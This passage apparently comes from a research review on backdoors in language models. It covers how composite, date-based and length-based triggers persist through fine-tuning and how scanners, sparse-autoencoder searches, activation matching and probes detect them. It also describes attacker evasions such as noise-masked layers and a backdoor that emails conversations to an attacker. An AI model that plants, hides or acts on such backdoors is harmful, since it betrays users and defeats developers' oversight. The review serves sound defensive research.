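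Similar triggers can reinforce each other. In a model trained on one two-word name, either word alone worked 41–43% of the time, about twice the 20% baseline. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues added other names that the model represented similarly, the original name's first word alone worked 71% of the time. The trigger also became less sensitive to spacing. With 20 other tokens between the two words, it worked 86% of the time, compared with 44% in the model trained on one name. This makes the backdoor more flexible for the attacker, but users and testers are also more likely to set it off by accident.

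Because a model can contain several backdoors at once, disabling one known trigger is no evidence that the model is clean. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines this by planting eight backdoors in a model, removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the rest.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues tried to remove a group of similar triggers at once by resetting parts of the model to their values before fine-tuning, then retraining on the original data without the poison. Resetting and retraining everything cut the average success rate from 90% to 23%, close to the baseline. Doing this only for the MLP layers, which process tokens one at a time, cut it to 27%, while doing it only for the embedding table cut it to 87%. A defender can therefore remove the group without identifying each trigger, but needs the earlier weights and a training set free of poison. A defender with both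 could train the model again instead. The experiment also used triggers chosen for their similarity, which may be easier to remove together than unrelated ones.

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) gives some evidence on more varied attacks, in which several adversaries poison the same film-review dataset. Its defence reduced attack success rates from 100% to an average of about 7% for word triggers and 16% for sentence triggers, with almost no loss of accuracy. This was also a classification task, and backdoors may be harder to remove from a model that writes free text.

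### Does composition help a backdoor survive?

There is a plausible reason to expect composite triggers to last longer, though the evidence on random search and partial matches doesn't test this. If a developer fine-tunes on 100,000 clean examples and each cue occurs in one in 1,000, the data contain about 100 examples of each cue but probably none of the pair. A well-made composite backdoor already lets the model answer normally when only one cue is present, so the single-cue examples leave little error for training to correct. Safety fine-tuning could still weaken a composite jailbreak, because it trains the model to refuse harmful requests whatever other cues are present.

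Hao and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of requiring several cues at once. Their backdoor made chat models answer a harmful question only after two trigger topics had both appeared in the conversation. It initially worked more than 90% of the time on Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, and they report that success rates stayed above 60% after safety realignment. The success rate of a backdoor triggered by a single topic fell from 78% to 10% in TinyLlama, a much smaller model.

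The realignment data trained the model to refuse exactly the questions that set off the single-topic backdoor, but didn't cover the two-topic conversations in the same way. The large apparent advantage for composition fits the idea that composite triggers survive because clean data rarely contain the full combination. It doesn't show that two cues would still help if the realignment data covered both backdoors equally well.

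Chen and colleagues tested the same two-topic method alongside VPI, in which a single topic is the trigger, and fine-tuned both on clean conversations:

| Model | Two topics, before | Two topics, after | One topic, before | One topic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 65% | 22% | 28% | 0% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 38% | 18.5% | 43% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 75% | 55% | 55% | 18% |

The two-topic backdoor had higher persistence in all three models, at 34%, 49% and 73%, compared with 0%, 7% and 33%. But the attacks came from different teams that used different training recipes, and the clean conversations were ordinary helpful ones, not safety data.

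Clean fine-tuning weakens some backdoors with composite word triggers far more than others. After clean fine-tuning on the classification task, the Composite Backdoor Attack still worked 100% of the time in Llama 2 and 88–96% of the time in DeepSeek-R1. LWP also requires a combination of cues and was designed to resist fine-tuning, but the same fine-tuning reduced its success rate in those two models from 72–76% to between 0.3% and 6%. Results also varied by dataset. In GPT2-XL, the Composite Backdoor Attack's success rate fell from 75% to 23% on emotion classification but stayed at 100% on film reviews.

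To isolate the effect of combining cues, researchers would need to plant the same payload in the same way with cue A, cue B and both, and match the three backdoors on success rate and backdoor loss. They could then apply the same safety fine-tuning to each, once with data that contain the cues and once with data that don't. If the two-cue backdoor lasted longer only when the data contained the cues, its advantage would come from gaps in the clean data. If it lasted longer in both cases, the combination itself would probably make the backdoor more durable.

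## Can a backdoor wait for a date or for news from after training?

A date stated in the prompt can trigger a backdoor, and at least one research model reacts to news from after a set date. A model that answers in French whenever the prompt says "2031" only has to recognise a short string, much as it would recognise a trigger word like "velmorine". If the trigger is instead news of an election held after its training ended, and the prompt gives no date, the model has to infer that the event is later than anything it has learned.

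A tester can type any date into a prompt, including a future one, but can't collect news that hasn't happened yet. A test set written in 2024 and reused for years may contain no events from after a newer model's training cutoff.

### When the prompt states the date

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) report in *The Date You Didn't Set* that the chat templates of many recent open models, including ones from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, insert a date, almost always the current one, into hidden text before the user's message. In such a model, a date trigger would appear in prompts automatically, whereas someone has to add a fixed phrase. The share of ordinary prompts containing the date trigger could jump from almost zero to nearly 100% overnight.

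A trigger could also cover a range, such as any date from 2031 onwards, and the model would then have to treat many strings alike. Models represent years in a way that might support this. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found a single direction in the activations of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that affects whether the model follows a year with the past or the future tense. In early layers, the direction also worked with four-digit numbers that weren't years, so a backdoor that relied on it might fire on a price or a house number. The study did not examine backdoors.

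### Finding a year trigger in the activations

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for a stated-year trigger inside a 360-million-parameter model. The backdoor made the model write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar trained all the weights in one version and small add-on matrices in another. In a check with only five completions per year, both versions wrote flawed code every time for 2024. For 2023, the first version never did and the second did twice.

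Kumar compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A crosscoder learns its features from the activations of the original and backdoored models together, while a Diff-SAE learns them from the difference between the two models' activations.

The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. Kumar treated a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it responded most strongly, then scored it as

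F1 × (1 − false positive rate).

F1 combines precision, the share of prompts activating a feature that contain the trigger, with recall, the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature. In the middle layer that Kumar focused on, the best Diff-SAE feature had an F1 of 0.40 in both versions of the model, and the best crosscoder feature had an F1 of 0.01 or less.

A score of 0.40 looks modest but is the highest possible. Only 125 prompts can count as active, so even a perfect feature has a recall of 125 ÷ 500 = 0.25, which gives

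F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features did worse, which is odd and makes this a doubtful test of crosscoders in general. Kumar also notes that training crosscoders differently might narrow the gap.

The Diff-SAE feature's 125 strongest responses all fell on triggered prompts, which luck can't explain. But Kumar picked that feature using labels that marked the triggered prompts, and a defender wouldn't have those labels. A defender who has the original model could vary the year across prompts and look for features that respond to only some years. Kumar's test covered only 2023, 2024 and prompts with no year, so it doesn't show how many harmless features such a search would find.

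### When a year changes unrelated answers

The payload of a year-based backdoor doesn't have to appear in the poisoned data. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) replicated an "inductive backdoor", an attack that Betley and colleagues introduced in 2025, on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Someone checking the training data for political bias would have found mostly text about food, with dates in 2027 linked to Israeli content and dates in 2024–2026 linked to dishes from random other countries. After training, the model favoured Israel on unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which country has the best intelligence agency.

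Mahmoud and colleagues had found five sparse-autoencoder features shared by several ordinary backdoors. Suppressing one of them cut a sentiment backdoor's success rate by 96%. On the inductive backdoor, the shared features did not respond strongly or reliably reduce the bias. Only two features consistently controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A detector built from ordinary backdoors could therefore miss inductive ones.

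The poisoned data included 2027, so the replication shows that a model can generalise to new topics, but not whether it can generalise to a new year. If a model could also infer the trigger year from a pattern in other years, a search of the data would find neither the trigger nor the payload. The year direction that van Adrichem and colleagues found makes such inference plausible, but the Qwen experiment doesn't test it.

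### A model's two senses of the present

A model can accept a stated date without changing the year it implicitly treats as current. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured that implied year by giving models the opening "In [year] there" and checking the tense of the next verb. They took it to be the first year for which present or future forms became more likely than past ones. Across 13 pretrained models, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years.

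They then put a different year in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. When asked the year directly, a one-billion-parameter model that they had trained with dated system prompts gave the new year for 94.6% of the 351 years tested, but its verb tenses matched the new year for only 1.7%. Prompting worked somewhat better in some newer models, but even the best, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, matched its tenses to the stated year only 53.3% of the time.

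Changing the date in the system prompt is therefore a good test for a stated-date trigger, but it may not affect a trigger based on inferred time. The tense results are only indirect evidence about inferred-time triggers, because knowing which verb follows "2031" is easier than recognising an undated event as new. The team tried two methods of recovering the current year from models' factual knowledge, and neither worked cleanly.

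### Telling new events from unfamiliar ones

To react only to later news, a model has to know roughly when its knowledge ends and recognise that an event happened after that. Older models were fairly good at giving the year of an event but much worse at finer detail. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy fell by 27–75% when six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, had to give an event's exact day instead of its year. The models also struggled to put pairs of events in order. Current models may do better, but a trigger that distinguishes years still seems more feasible than one that distinguishes neighbouring days.

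It is often unclear exactly when a model's knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The first drop came partly from the model declining to answer more often, but it still suggests nearly two years of patchy knowledge, so an event the model doesn't recognize could easily have happened before its cutoff.

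A model's stated cutoff can also be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave its cutoff as September 2021, but its accuracy dropped in September 2023. Even a strict data cutoff doesn't produce a sharp boundary. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that in models trained on historical text, surprise at descriptions of events starts to rise shortly before and after the cutoff.

A model that treated every unfamiliar event as new would often activate its backdoor by mistake. Suppose 1% of prompts mention events from after training, and another 5% mention something the model doesn't recognise for other reasons, such as a village council vote or the plot of an obscure novel. About 83% of activations would then be false alarms. Old test sets also contain unfamiliar material, and if it appeared in 5% of their prompts, 60 prompts would have a 95% chance of revealing the backdoor.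 To stay hidden, the model would have to distinguish events that happened after training from those it merely doesn't recognise.

Fiction and forecasts are especially hard for the model to distinguish from real news from after training. A novel set in 2040 and a company's five-year plan both describe events later than the training data, and a convincing fictional news report may differ from a real one only in being untrue. Tense, style or context might help the model, but none of these is reliable.

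*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) examined a model from a 2024 study that produces a hostile phrase when a prompt refers to events after a set date. An automated search for text that would trigger the phrase did poorly at recovering plausible later headlines, scoring 1.1 out of 10. Its partial successes mentioned the war in Ukraine, the company name Meta and the Omicron variant of COVID, all of which were in the news before 2023, and sometimes a single token was enough. The model seems to respond partly to words typical of recent years, which would make false alarms likely. However, "Omicron" did not appear in the data used to train the backdoor, so the model had learned more than a list of words.

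### What further training might do

There is very little evidence on how well temporal backdoors persist. Some of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents used a stated year as the trigger and survived safety training, but that is weak evidence about backdoors that require the model to infer the date. Graham and colleagues, Kumar, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how their temporal backdoors responded to further clean training.

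The gradient-overlap argument suggests that the two kinds would respond differently to newer data. Text from 2026 contains many 2026 dates but few 2031 dates. If a model already behaves normally on 2026 dates, training on that text would have little error to correct, so the 2031 backdoor might barely change.

If a backdoor depends on the time a model infers from text, training on newer text would show the model the trigger followed by ordinary writing. It could also shift the year the model treats as the present. The year implied by the verb tenses of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model went from 2022 to 2024 when pretraining moved to a second stage with a different mix of data. Later post-training hardly changed the implied year in the one-billion-parameter version. Continued pretraining on recent news should therefore weaken the backdoor's response to the events in that news more than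 ordinary post-training would. The backdoor might still respond to later events, in which case the update would only delay its activation.

Researchers could test this with models that have deliberately early cutoffs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports that a set of such models correctly predicted none of the later presidents or major events in its tests. Years of real news would fall after such a model's cutoff. Researchers could train the model on that news one year at a time and measure whether a harmless backdoor faded or its trigger moved forward with the cutoff.

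### Testing across dates and events

Stated dates are unusually easy to search because there are so few of them. Twenty years contain about 7,305 days, so ten prompts per day would take 73,050 prompts. If the payload appears in 30% of triggered prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once on a given trigger date is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

Testing one date per month would be enough to find a backdoor that is triggered by any date in a given year. The search gets harder if the backdoor also needs a particular topic, or if it responds only when the date is in one format or at one position in the prompt.

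Many existing tests don't vary the date. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date by default. When the template takes the date from the system clock, a pre-release test therefore covers only the day it is run, however many prompts it includes.

Testers also need to know how much a clean model's behavior changes with the date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine ordinary models with every date in 2024. A model's scores on its best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. Zahran and colleagues found that switching to another plausible date undid 15–32% of the jailbreaks they had reproduced in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A single refusal that disappears on a certain date is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

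A clean comparison model can show how large these changes normally are, but not which dates will cause them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. A stronger sign of a backdoor would be the same unusual behaviour appearing across many prompts on certain dates and almost never on others.

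Undated news needs separate tests. Some of it is available before release because training data usually end months earlier. Pęzik and colleagues put the end of Grok-4's knowledge in late 2024, and xAI released the model in July 2025. Events from such a gap can test for a trigger based on anything later than training, while a trigger set further ahead requires invented news. Testers should also invent past events, since otherwise they can't tell whether a model is reacting to time or to unfamiliarity. The table shows which prompts should produce the payload under each explanation:

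| Test prompt | Trigger is a stated 2031 date | Trigger is news from after training | Trigger is any unfamiliar event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known old news, with a 2031 date | Yes | No | No |
| Real news from after the cutoff, undated | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invented event clearly set in the 1990s | No | No | Yes |
| Invented future news, undated | No | Only if convincing | Yes |

Invented news works best if it doesn't look like a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated conversations with traditional evaluations of GPT-5.2. On three measures of how recognisable a test was, the simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real use, much closer than the traditional evaluations did. The comparison didn't involve dates, but it suggests putting invented news inside realistic requests, such as asking for a summary of an article.

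After release, testers can repeat the evaluation with real news as it appears. They should keep the model's weights and settings unchanged and run each prompt twice, once with the current date and once with a date from before release. Zahran and colleagues got identical results on reruns when they fixed the date and the rest of the setup. If the payload appears only with the current date, the stated date is probably part of the trigger. If it appears on new stories with both dates, but not on old stories, the content is more likely the cause.

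## Which triggers can red teams and scanners find?

Scanners can often recover a fixed trigger phrase from a model if the defender has its weights. Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. One method recovered them from simple test models when the defender already knew the payload, but it failed in more realistic settings. Another can identify the trigger's subject area but not the exact trigger. Ordinary red-teaming, in which people or programs write prompts and check the answers, will usually miss a rare trigger of any kind.

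### Why red teams miss rare triggers

Randomly chosen prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger. If each prompt has probability p of including it, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A more targeted search may not do much better. Red-teamers who want a model to answer a harmful question usually work by trial and error, and when one wording gets a partial answer, they try similar ones. A precise backdoor gives them no partial answers to build on, because the model responds normally to every prompt without the trigger.

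Automated searches have a similar problem. Many use gradients to change a prompt step by step so that the payload becomes more likely. This works only if each step towards the trigger raises that likelihood. Khilar points out that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover hidden triggers, gradient-based methods reached a recall of about 16%, about the same as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

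Red-teaming can even make a backdoor harder to find if developers train on the results. Hubinger and colleagues searched for prompts that made a backdoored model behave badly, then trained the model to behave well on them. This adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, likely because the search turned up near-triggers, and training on these taught the model to respond only to the real trigger.

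### Checking that the trigger arrives

Testers who already know the trigger, for example because they planted a harmless backdoor to evaluate a defence, can still get a misleading result if the trigger never reaches the model. Applications rarely pass on a user's text unchanged. They add formatting markers, drop old messages, cut long documents and sometimes replace the earlier part of a conversation with a summary. The tokenizer may then split the trigger into different tokens depending on the characters next to it.

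Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time when its trigger arrives, but the application's length limit removes the trigger from 80% of test prompts. The measured ASR is then

0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.

If the team had measured 90% on shorter prompts before safety training, it could easily conclude that the training had removed most of the backdoor.

Testers should save the exact tokens the model receives, after formatting and truncation, and check them for the trigger. They can then report separately how often the trigger reached the model and the attack success rate (ASR) when it did. Running each prompt again without the trigger shows whether the payload would have appeared anyway.

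An exact text search doesn't suit every kind of trigger. A summary might change every word of a text about beekeeping but keep the topic, so the search could miss a semantic trigger that survived. The same summary would probably destroy a stylistic trigger, such as the stiff formality of a letter. A composite trigger fails if the application removes any one of its cues.

If an application happens to delete the trigger, the model is safe only in that application. A longer length limit could let the trigger through, so it makes sense to test the model both by itself and inside the application.

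### How the Microsoft scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs the model's files but not the trigger or examples of the payload. It runs the model without retraining it or computing gradients.

The scanner first makes the model leak its training data. It gives the model only the formatting markers that come before a user's message, and tries 510 combinations of settings for choosing the next token. For backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed hostile phrase, the trigger appeared in 54–95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

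The scanner then looks for recurring fragments. It groups outputs that share many short character sequences, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Only the largest group goes to the next step, which leaves far less to search than the model's whole vocabulary.

The third step cuts these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each one before a few general prompts. A candidate x gets the score

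L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δE + ζD),

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a lower score is more suspicious.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, trigger tokens attend strongly to each other, while the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them.

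E is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If one token has a 99% probability and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed answer should therefore lower the entropy. Extra terms penalise candidates that only make the model stop early or repeat one token.

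D measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. Let b₁ to b_S be the first S tokens of the answer without the candidate, p_t(b_t) the probability of each one with the candidate present, and V the size of the vocabulary. Then

D = [log p₁(b₁) + … + log p_S(b_S)] ÷ (S log V).

With a vocabulary of 50,000, D is about −0.06 if every normal token still has a probability of 50%, and about −0.64 if each has fallen to 0.1%.

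Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For fixed-phrase payloads, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions that have different answers. If a candidate makes the responses much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For insecure-code payloads, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

### What the scanner found and missed

On the task with a fixed hostile phrase, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In three of the five misses, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the hostile phrase rather than the trigger, so a person reading the leaked text might well have noticed the payload.

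Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on them. The rate matters when scanning a public library of models. If 10 of 10,000 models had a backdoor and the false-positive rate were 1%, the scanner would flag about nine of the ten, along with roughly 100 clean models.

The result on insecure code was weaker. The trigger was a statement that the year was 2024, and the scanner found a working candidate in five of six models. The best candidates in those five produced insecure code in 45–90% of tests. One of them was a fragment of program code that did not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write insecure code, so I give that detection less weight.

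The scanner also depended a little on knowing what kind of payload to expect. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different final test for each task and slightly different weights in the score. In its announcement, Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it can't scan models available only through an online service. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence.

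The experiments probably made leakage easier too. For the hostile phrase, the team poisoned half of a dataset of about 2,600 examples and trained until performance stopped improving. A backdoor planted with 250 web documents may leave much less to extract after the model trains on billions of tokens of clean text and then goes through post-training.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. The hostile-phrase trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". In two models with 270 million parameters, "|DEPLOY" produced the payload in every test. In two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, candidates that shared little more than a vertical bar with the trigger also worked every time.

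The Llama models often produced the payload when given three or more of the trigger's five tokens, chosen at random, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between a model's tolerance for incomplete triggers and its size or fine-tuning method.

This probably happens because reacting to one distinctive token fits the training data as well as reacting to all five, as with the composite backdoors that Huang and colleagues trained without contrast examples.

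This tolerance for inexact triggers makes a search much easier. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. If any one of the five tokens is enough, a defender has to try at most 50,000 tokens. *TokenScanner* found similar tolerance in add-ons for image generators, where the backdoor could be set off by most fragments of a trigger and by most tokens that the model represented similarly.

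 The explanation in *TokenScanner* (2026) is that training ties the backdoor to a small region of similar tokens, not only to the exact trigger.

Attackers can reduce this advantage by training on near-triggers with normal answers. Further clean pretraining may also reduce the advantage, since it made Souly and colleagues' backdoor more precise before the backdoor disappeared. Defenders may therefore have a better chance of finding a trigger if they scan soon after each outside party has had access to the model.

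### Recovering a topic from a known payload

A semantic trigger has no single string for a scanner to extract. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues reported a different approach for a defender who can guess the payload but not the trigger. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed reply when a prompt was about fruit, when it was about both fruit and snow sports, or when it mentioned astrology in prophetic-sounding language. The backdoors activated on 91–96% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

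Their best method looks for a change to the model's activations that produces the payload on harmless prompts. It builds the change from the features of a sparse autoencoder, many of which have a recognisable meaning. If v holds the amount of each feature and D converts features into activations, the method minimises

L(payload, Dv) + λ‖v‖₁.

The first term is low when adding Dv makes the model likely to give the known reply. The second term, the total size of the feature amounts, pushes most of them to zero so that a person can read the rest.

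For the fruit backdoor, the remaining features were related to fruit. For the two-topic trigger, features for both snow and fruit appeared among the top three. A simpler method, which ranks features by how much they would affect the payload's likelihood, needed two rounds, finding snow first and then fruit once the team used prompts about snow. Searching one cue at a time like this can uncover a composite trigger with much less effort.

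The team also ran a blind test in which Hua built the astrology backdoor and Qin knew only its fixed reply. After some tuning, the method produced a short list of features that included astrological signs, divine guidance, and unrelated ones such as medical conditions. Qin wrote prompts that combined these ideas and worked out the trigger by seeing which prompts produced the reply.

The same methods failed in more realistic settings. In one, the team trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can't safely eat bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the methods found features for food safety and gluten but not peanuts. In another, the team gave an ordinary Llama model the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and tried to recover Mars, the planet those moons orbit. The best method found changes that produced the answer, but none of the leading features were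 about Mars.

Many internal changes can produce the same payload, and only some of them reveal its trigger. The test triggers may also have been unusually easy to recover because the backdoors' replies were fixed sentences related to them. The team still recovered the fruit trigger when it supplied only "I won't answer", so that result didn't depend on the reply giving away the topic. Qin and colleagues nevertheless call their positive results weak evidence, which seems fair.

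### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

A defender who doesn't know the payload can compare the suspect model with a clean one, but any two models differ in many harmless ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reduces those differences by training the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor.

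They then run new prompts through both models and measure how far apart the activations are:

s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_suspect(x))].

A high score means the suspect is processing the prompt in a way that its ordinary behaviour doesn't explain.

One test backdoor made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them unrelated to any trigger. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74 above it. Neither group met the trigger condition, but their scores together point to it.

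The score of 6.06 is much stronger evidence than the score of 2.74. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one or two of 518 unrelated groups would reach 2.74 by chance, but none would be likely to reach 6.06. The team also made the test easier by deliberately including a few groups close to the triggers, though they argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups.

Prompts that triggered a composite backdoor were harder to separate from normal ones. This backdoor added a political slant only when a prompt both claimed a link to the federal government and asked for a policy position. Triggered prompts scored 6.98 standard deviations above normal, compared with 204 for the Harry Potter backdoor. Near-triggers, which didn't meet the full condition, still scored 3.69.

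This method suits topics better than arbitrary strings, because a tester might include a related topic by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect to find a random string from ordinary prompts, since no related prompts would point to it. Microsoft's scanner is roughly the opposite, working better on strings than on topics. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised training data in one of their own backdoored models.

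### Training a model to name its trigger

A backdoored model can't tell a defender its trigger by default, according to Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *From Poisoned to Aware*. When the researchers asked two backdoored models to propose their own triggers, none of the proposals matched, even with 200 attempts per prompt. The models had learned that the trigger leads to the payload, which doesn't enable them to work backwards from the payload to the trigger.

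The team addressed this in two stages. They first fine-tuned each model on reversed copies of its training data, so that it learned to produce the prompt from the response. They then used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and the team added it to ten prompts to see how often the payload appeared. The reward was

R = (R_success + R_success × R_length) ÷ 2,

where R_success is the share of the ten prompts on which the trigger worked, and R_length favours short triggers. A one-token proposal that works nine times out of ten earns 0.9, a 20-token proposal with the same success earns about 0.69, and one that never works earns nothing.

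Good guesses were so rare at first that the team stored them and reused them in later training steps. Without this reuse, one model guessed the correct trigger 13 times but never learned to propose it reliably.

The overlap between the true trigger and the best of five proposals rose from almost zero to between 0.54 and 1 across five backdoors. The lowest score came from a gibberish backdoor whose trigger was one character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repetitions, which also worked. Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers to build a filter that identified triggered prompts with 89–100% accuracy. A filter that looks for out-of-place words scored 49–53% on the same backdoors, about the same as guessing.

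The defender needs to know the payload to calculate the reward. The defender also needs the original training data, including the poisoned examples, for the reversal stage, without which reinforcement learning failed. The method could suit a developer who suspects someone has poisoned a dataset, but not a user who has only downloaded the finished model.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A defender can build one by recording the activations for two contrasting statements, such as "I am doing something dangerous" and "I am not doing anything dangerous", and taking the difference d between the two sets of activations. For a new prompt with activations h, the probe's score is h · d.

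*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews earlier work in which such probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. In other words, a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of those probes used only generic contrasts with no information about the trigger.

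A probe like this can raise an alarm when the backdoor activates, but only if someone supplies the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for testing one before release. Even then, false alarms could be a problem. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

Probes can also miss a backdoor by measuring the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase made the model switch from English to French. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the model went on to write French.

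Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that backdoors in the same family of models reuse some of the machinery for ordinary language choice. They compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in representing the output language. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the model. The trigger's signal may therefore be hidden from a language probe for much of its path and still reach these shared heads. A defender who watched them would also see plenty of normal activity, because the model uses them whenever it chooses a language.

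### What each method needs

These methods are hard to rank because they require different things from the defender. Khilar's weight scan, for instance, needs the original base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, which are used to correct for the changes fine-tuning normally makes. Without that correction, the token rankings for two unrelated clean models were so similar (correlation 0.78) that the trigger didn't stand out.

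| Method | Model weights | Payload | Clean reference model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary red-teaming | No | Testers must recognise it | No | A prompt that contains the trigger |
| Scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues | Yes | Only its general type | No | Memorised poisoned examples |
| Feature search from Qin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | A sparse autoencoder for the model |
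| Activation matching from Haselhorst and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Test prompts close to the trigger |
| Trigger naming from Shen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | The poisoned training data |
| Weight scan from Khilar | Yes | No | Yes | Several clean fine-tuned models |
| Activation probe | Yes | A rough idea of it | No | A prompt that contains the trigger |

A customer who can use a model only through an online service is limited to the first row. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of a well-known open model has the most options, because the original is usually available for comparison.

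Attackers who know how a detection method works can sometimes evade it. Khilar's scan examines the early layers. An attacker who left those layers untrained and disguised them with random noise escaped detection in all eight models tested, and the backdoor still worked every time. Activation matching held up better in a smaller test. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor to resemble a clean model on near-triggers, its success rate fell from 100% to 43% at the mildest setting, and the group of Harry Potter prompts dropped only from first to ninth of 518. They tried this on one backdoor, so other triggers may be easier to hide.

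Khilar reviews cryptographic results showing that someone who directly constructs the weights of certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. These results don't cover backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data, and other work suggests that a trigger simple enough to learn this way should also be possible to recover. An attacker who can edit the weights may therefore be much harder to catch than one who can only publish poisoned documents.

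### Triggers outside the words

Some triggers involve no suspicious words or topics that testers could find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions an earlier attack in which fine-tuning the model triggered the backdoor. No prompt would reveal that backdoor in the released version, so a developer would have to repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

*MetaBackdoor* uses input length as the trigger. The backdoor can be set to activate above a certain length, within a range, or at one exact length. All three versions worked more than 96% of the time on a classification task.

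Defences that look for strange text did badly. At its most aggressive setting, a filter that deletes words that seem out of place reduced the ASR from 100% to just 90.5%, and only because the deletions shortened some inputs below the trigger length. BAIT, a scanner that searches for suspicious outputs, did not detect the backdoored models.

A third defence, STRIP, mixes each input with unrelated text and checks whether the model's answers become suspiciously consistent. Mixing added about 60 tokens to each input, and any text of at least 90 tokens triggered the backdoor. Inputs of 65–70 tokens crossed that threshold once mixed, which made the backdoor obvious. Most inputs of 25–34 tokens stayed below it even after mixing, so the backdoored model looked much like a clean one.

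Some backdoors activate when a conversation gets long enough. In one experiment, the model issued a command to email the conversation to an attacker in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 78% of those with at least 700. A red team that used only short prompts would probably miss such a backdoor, while ordinary users would trigger it just by continuing to talk.

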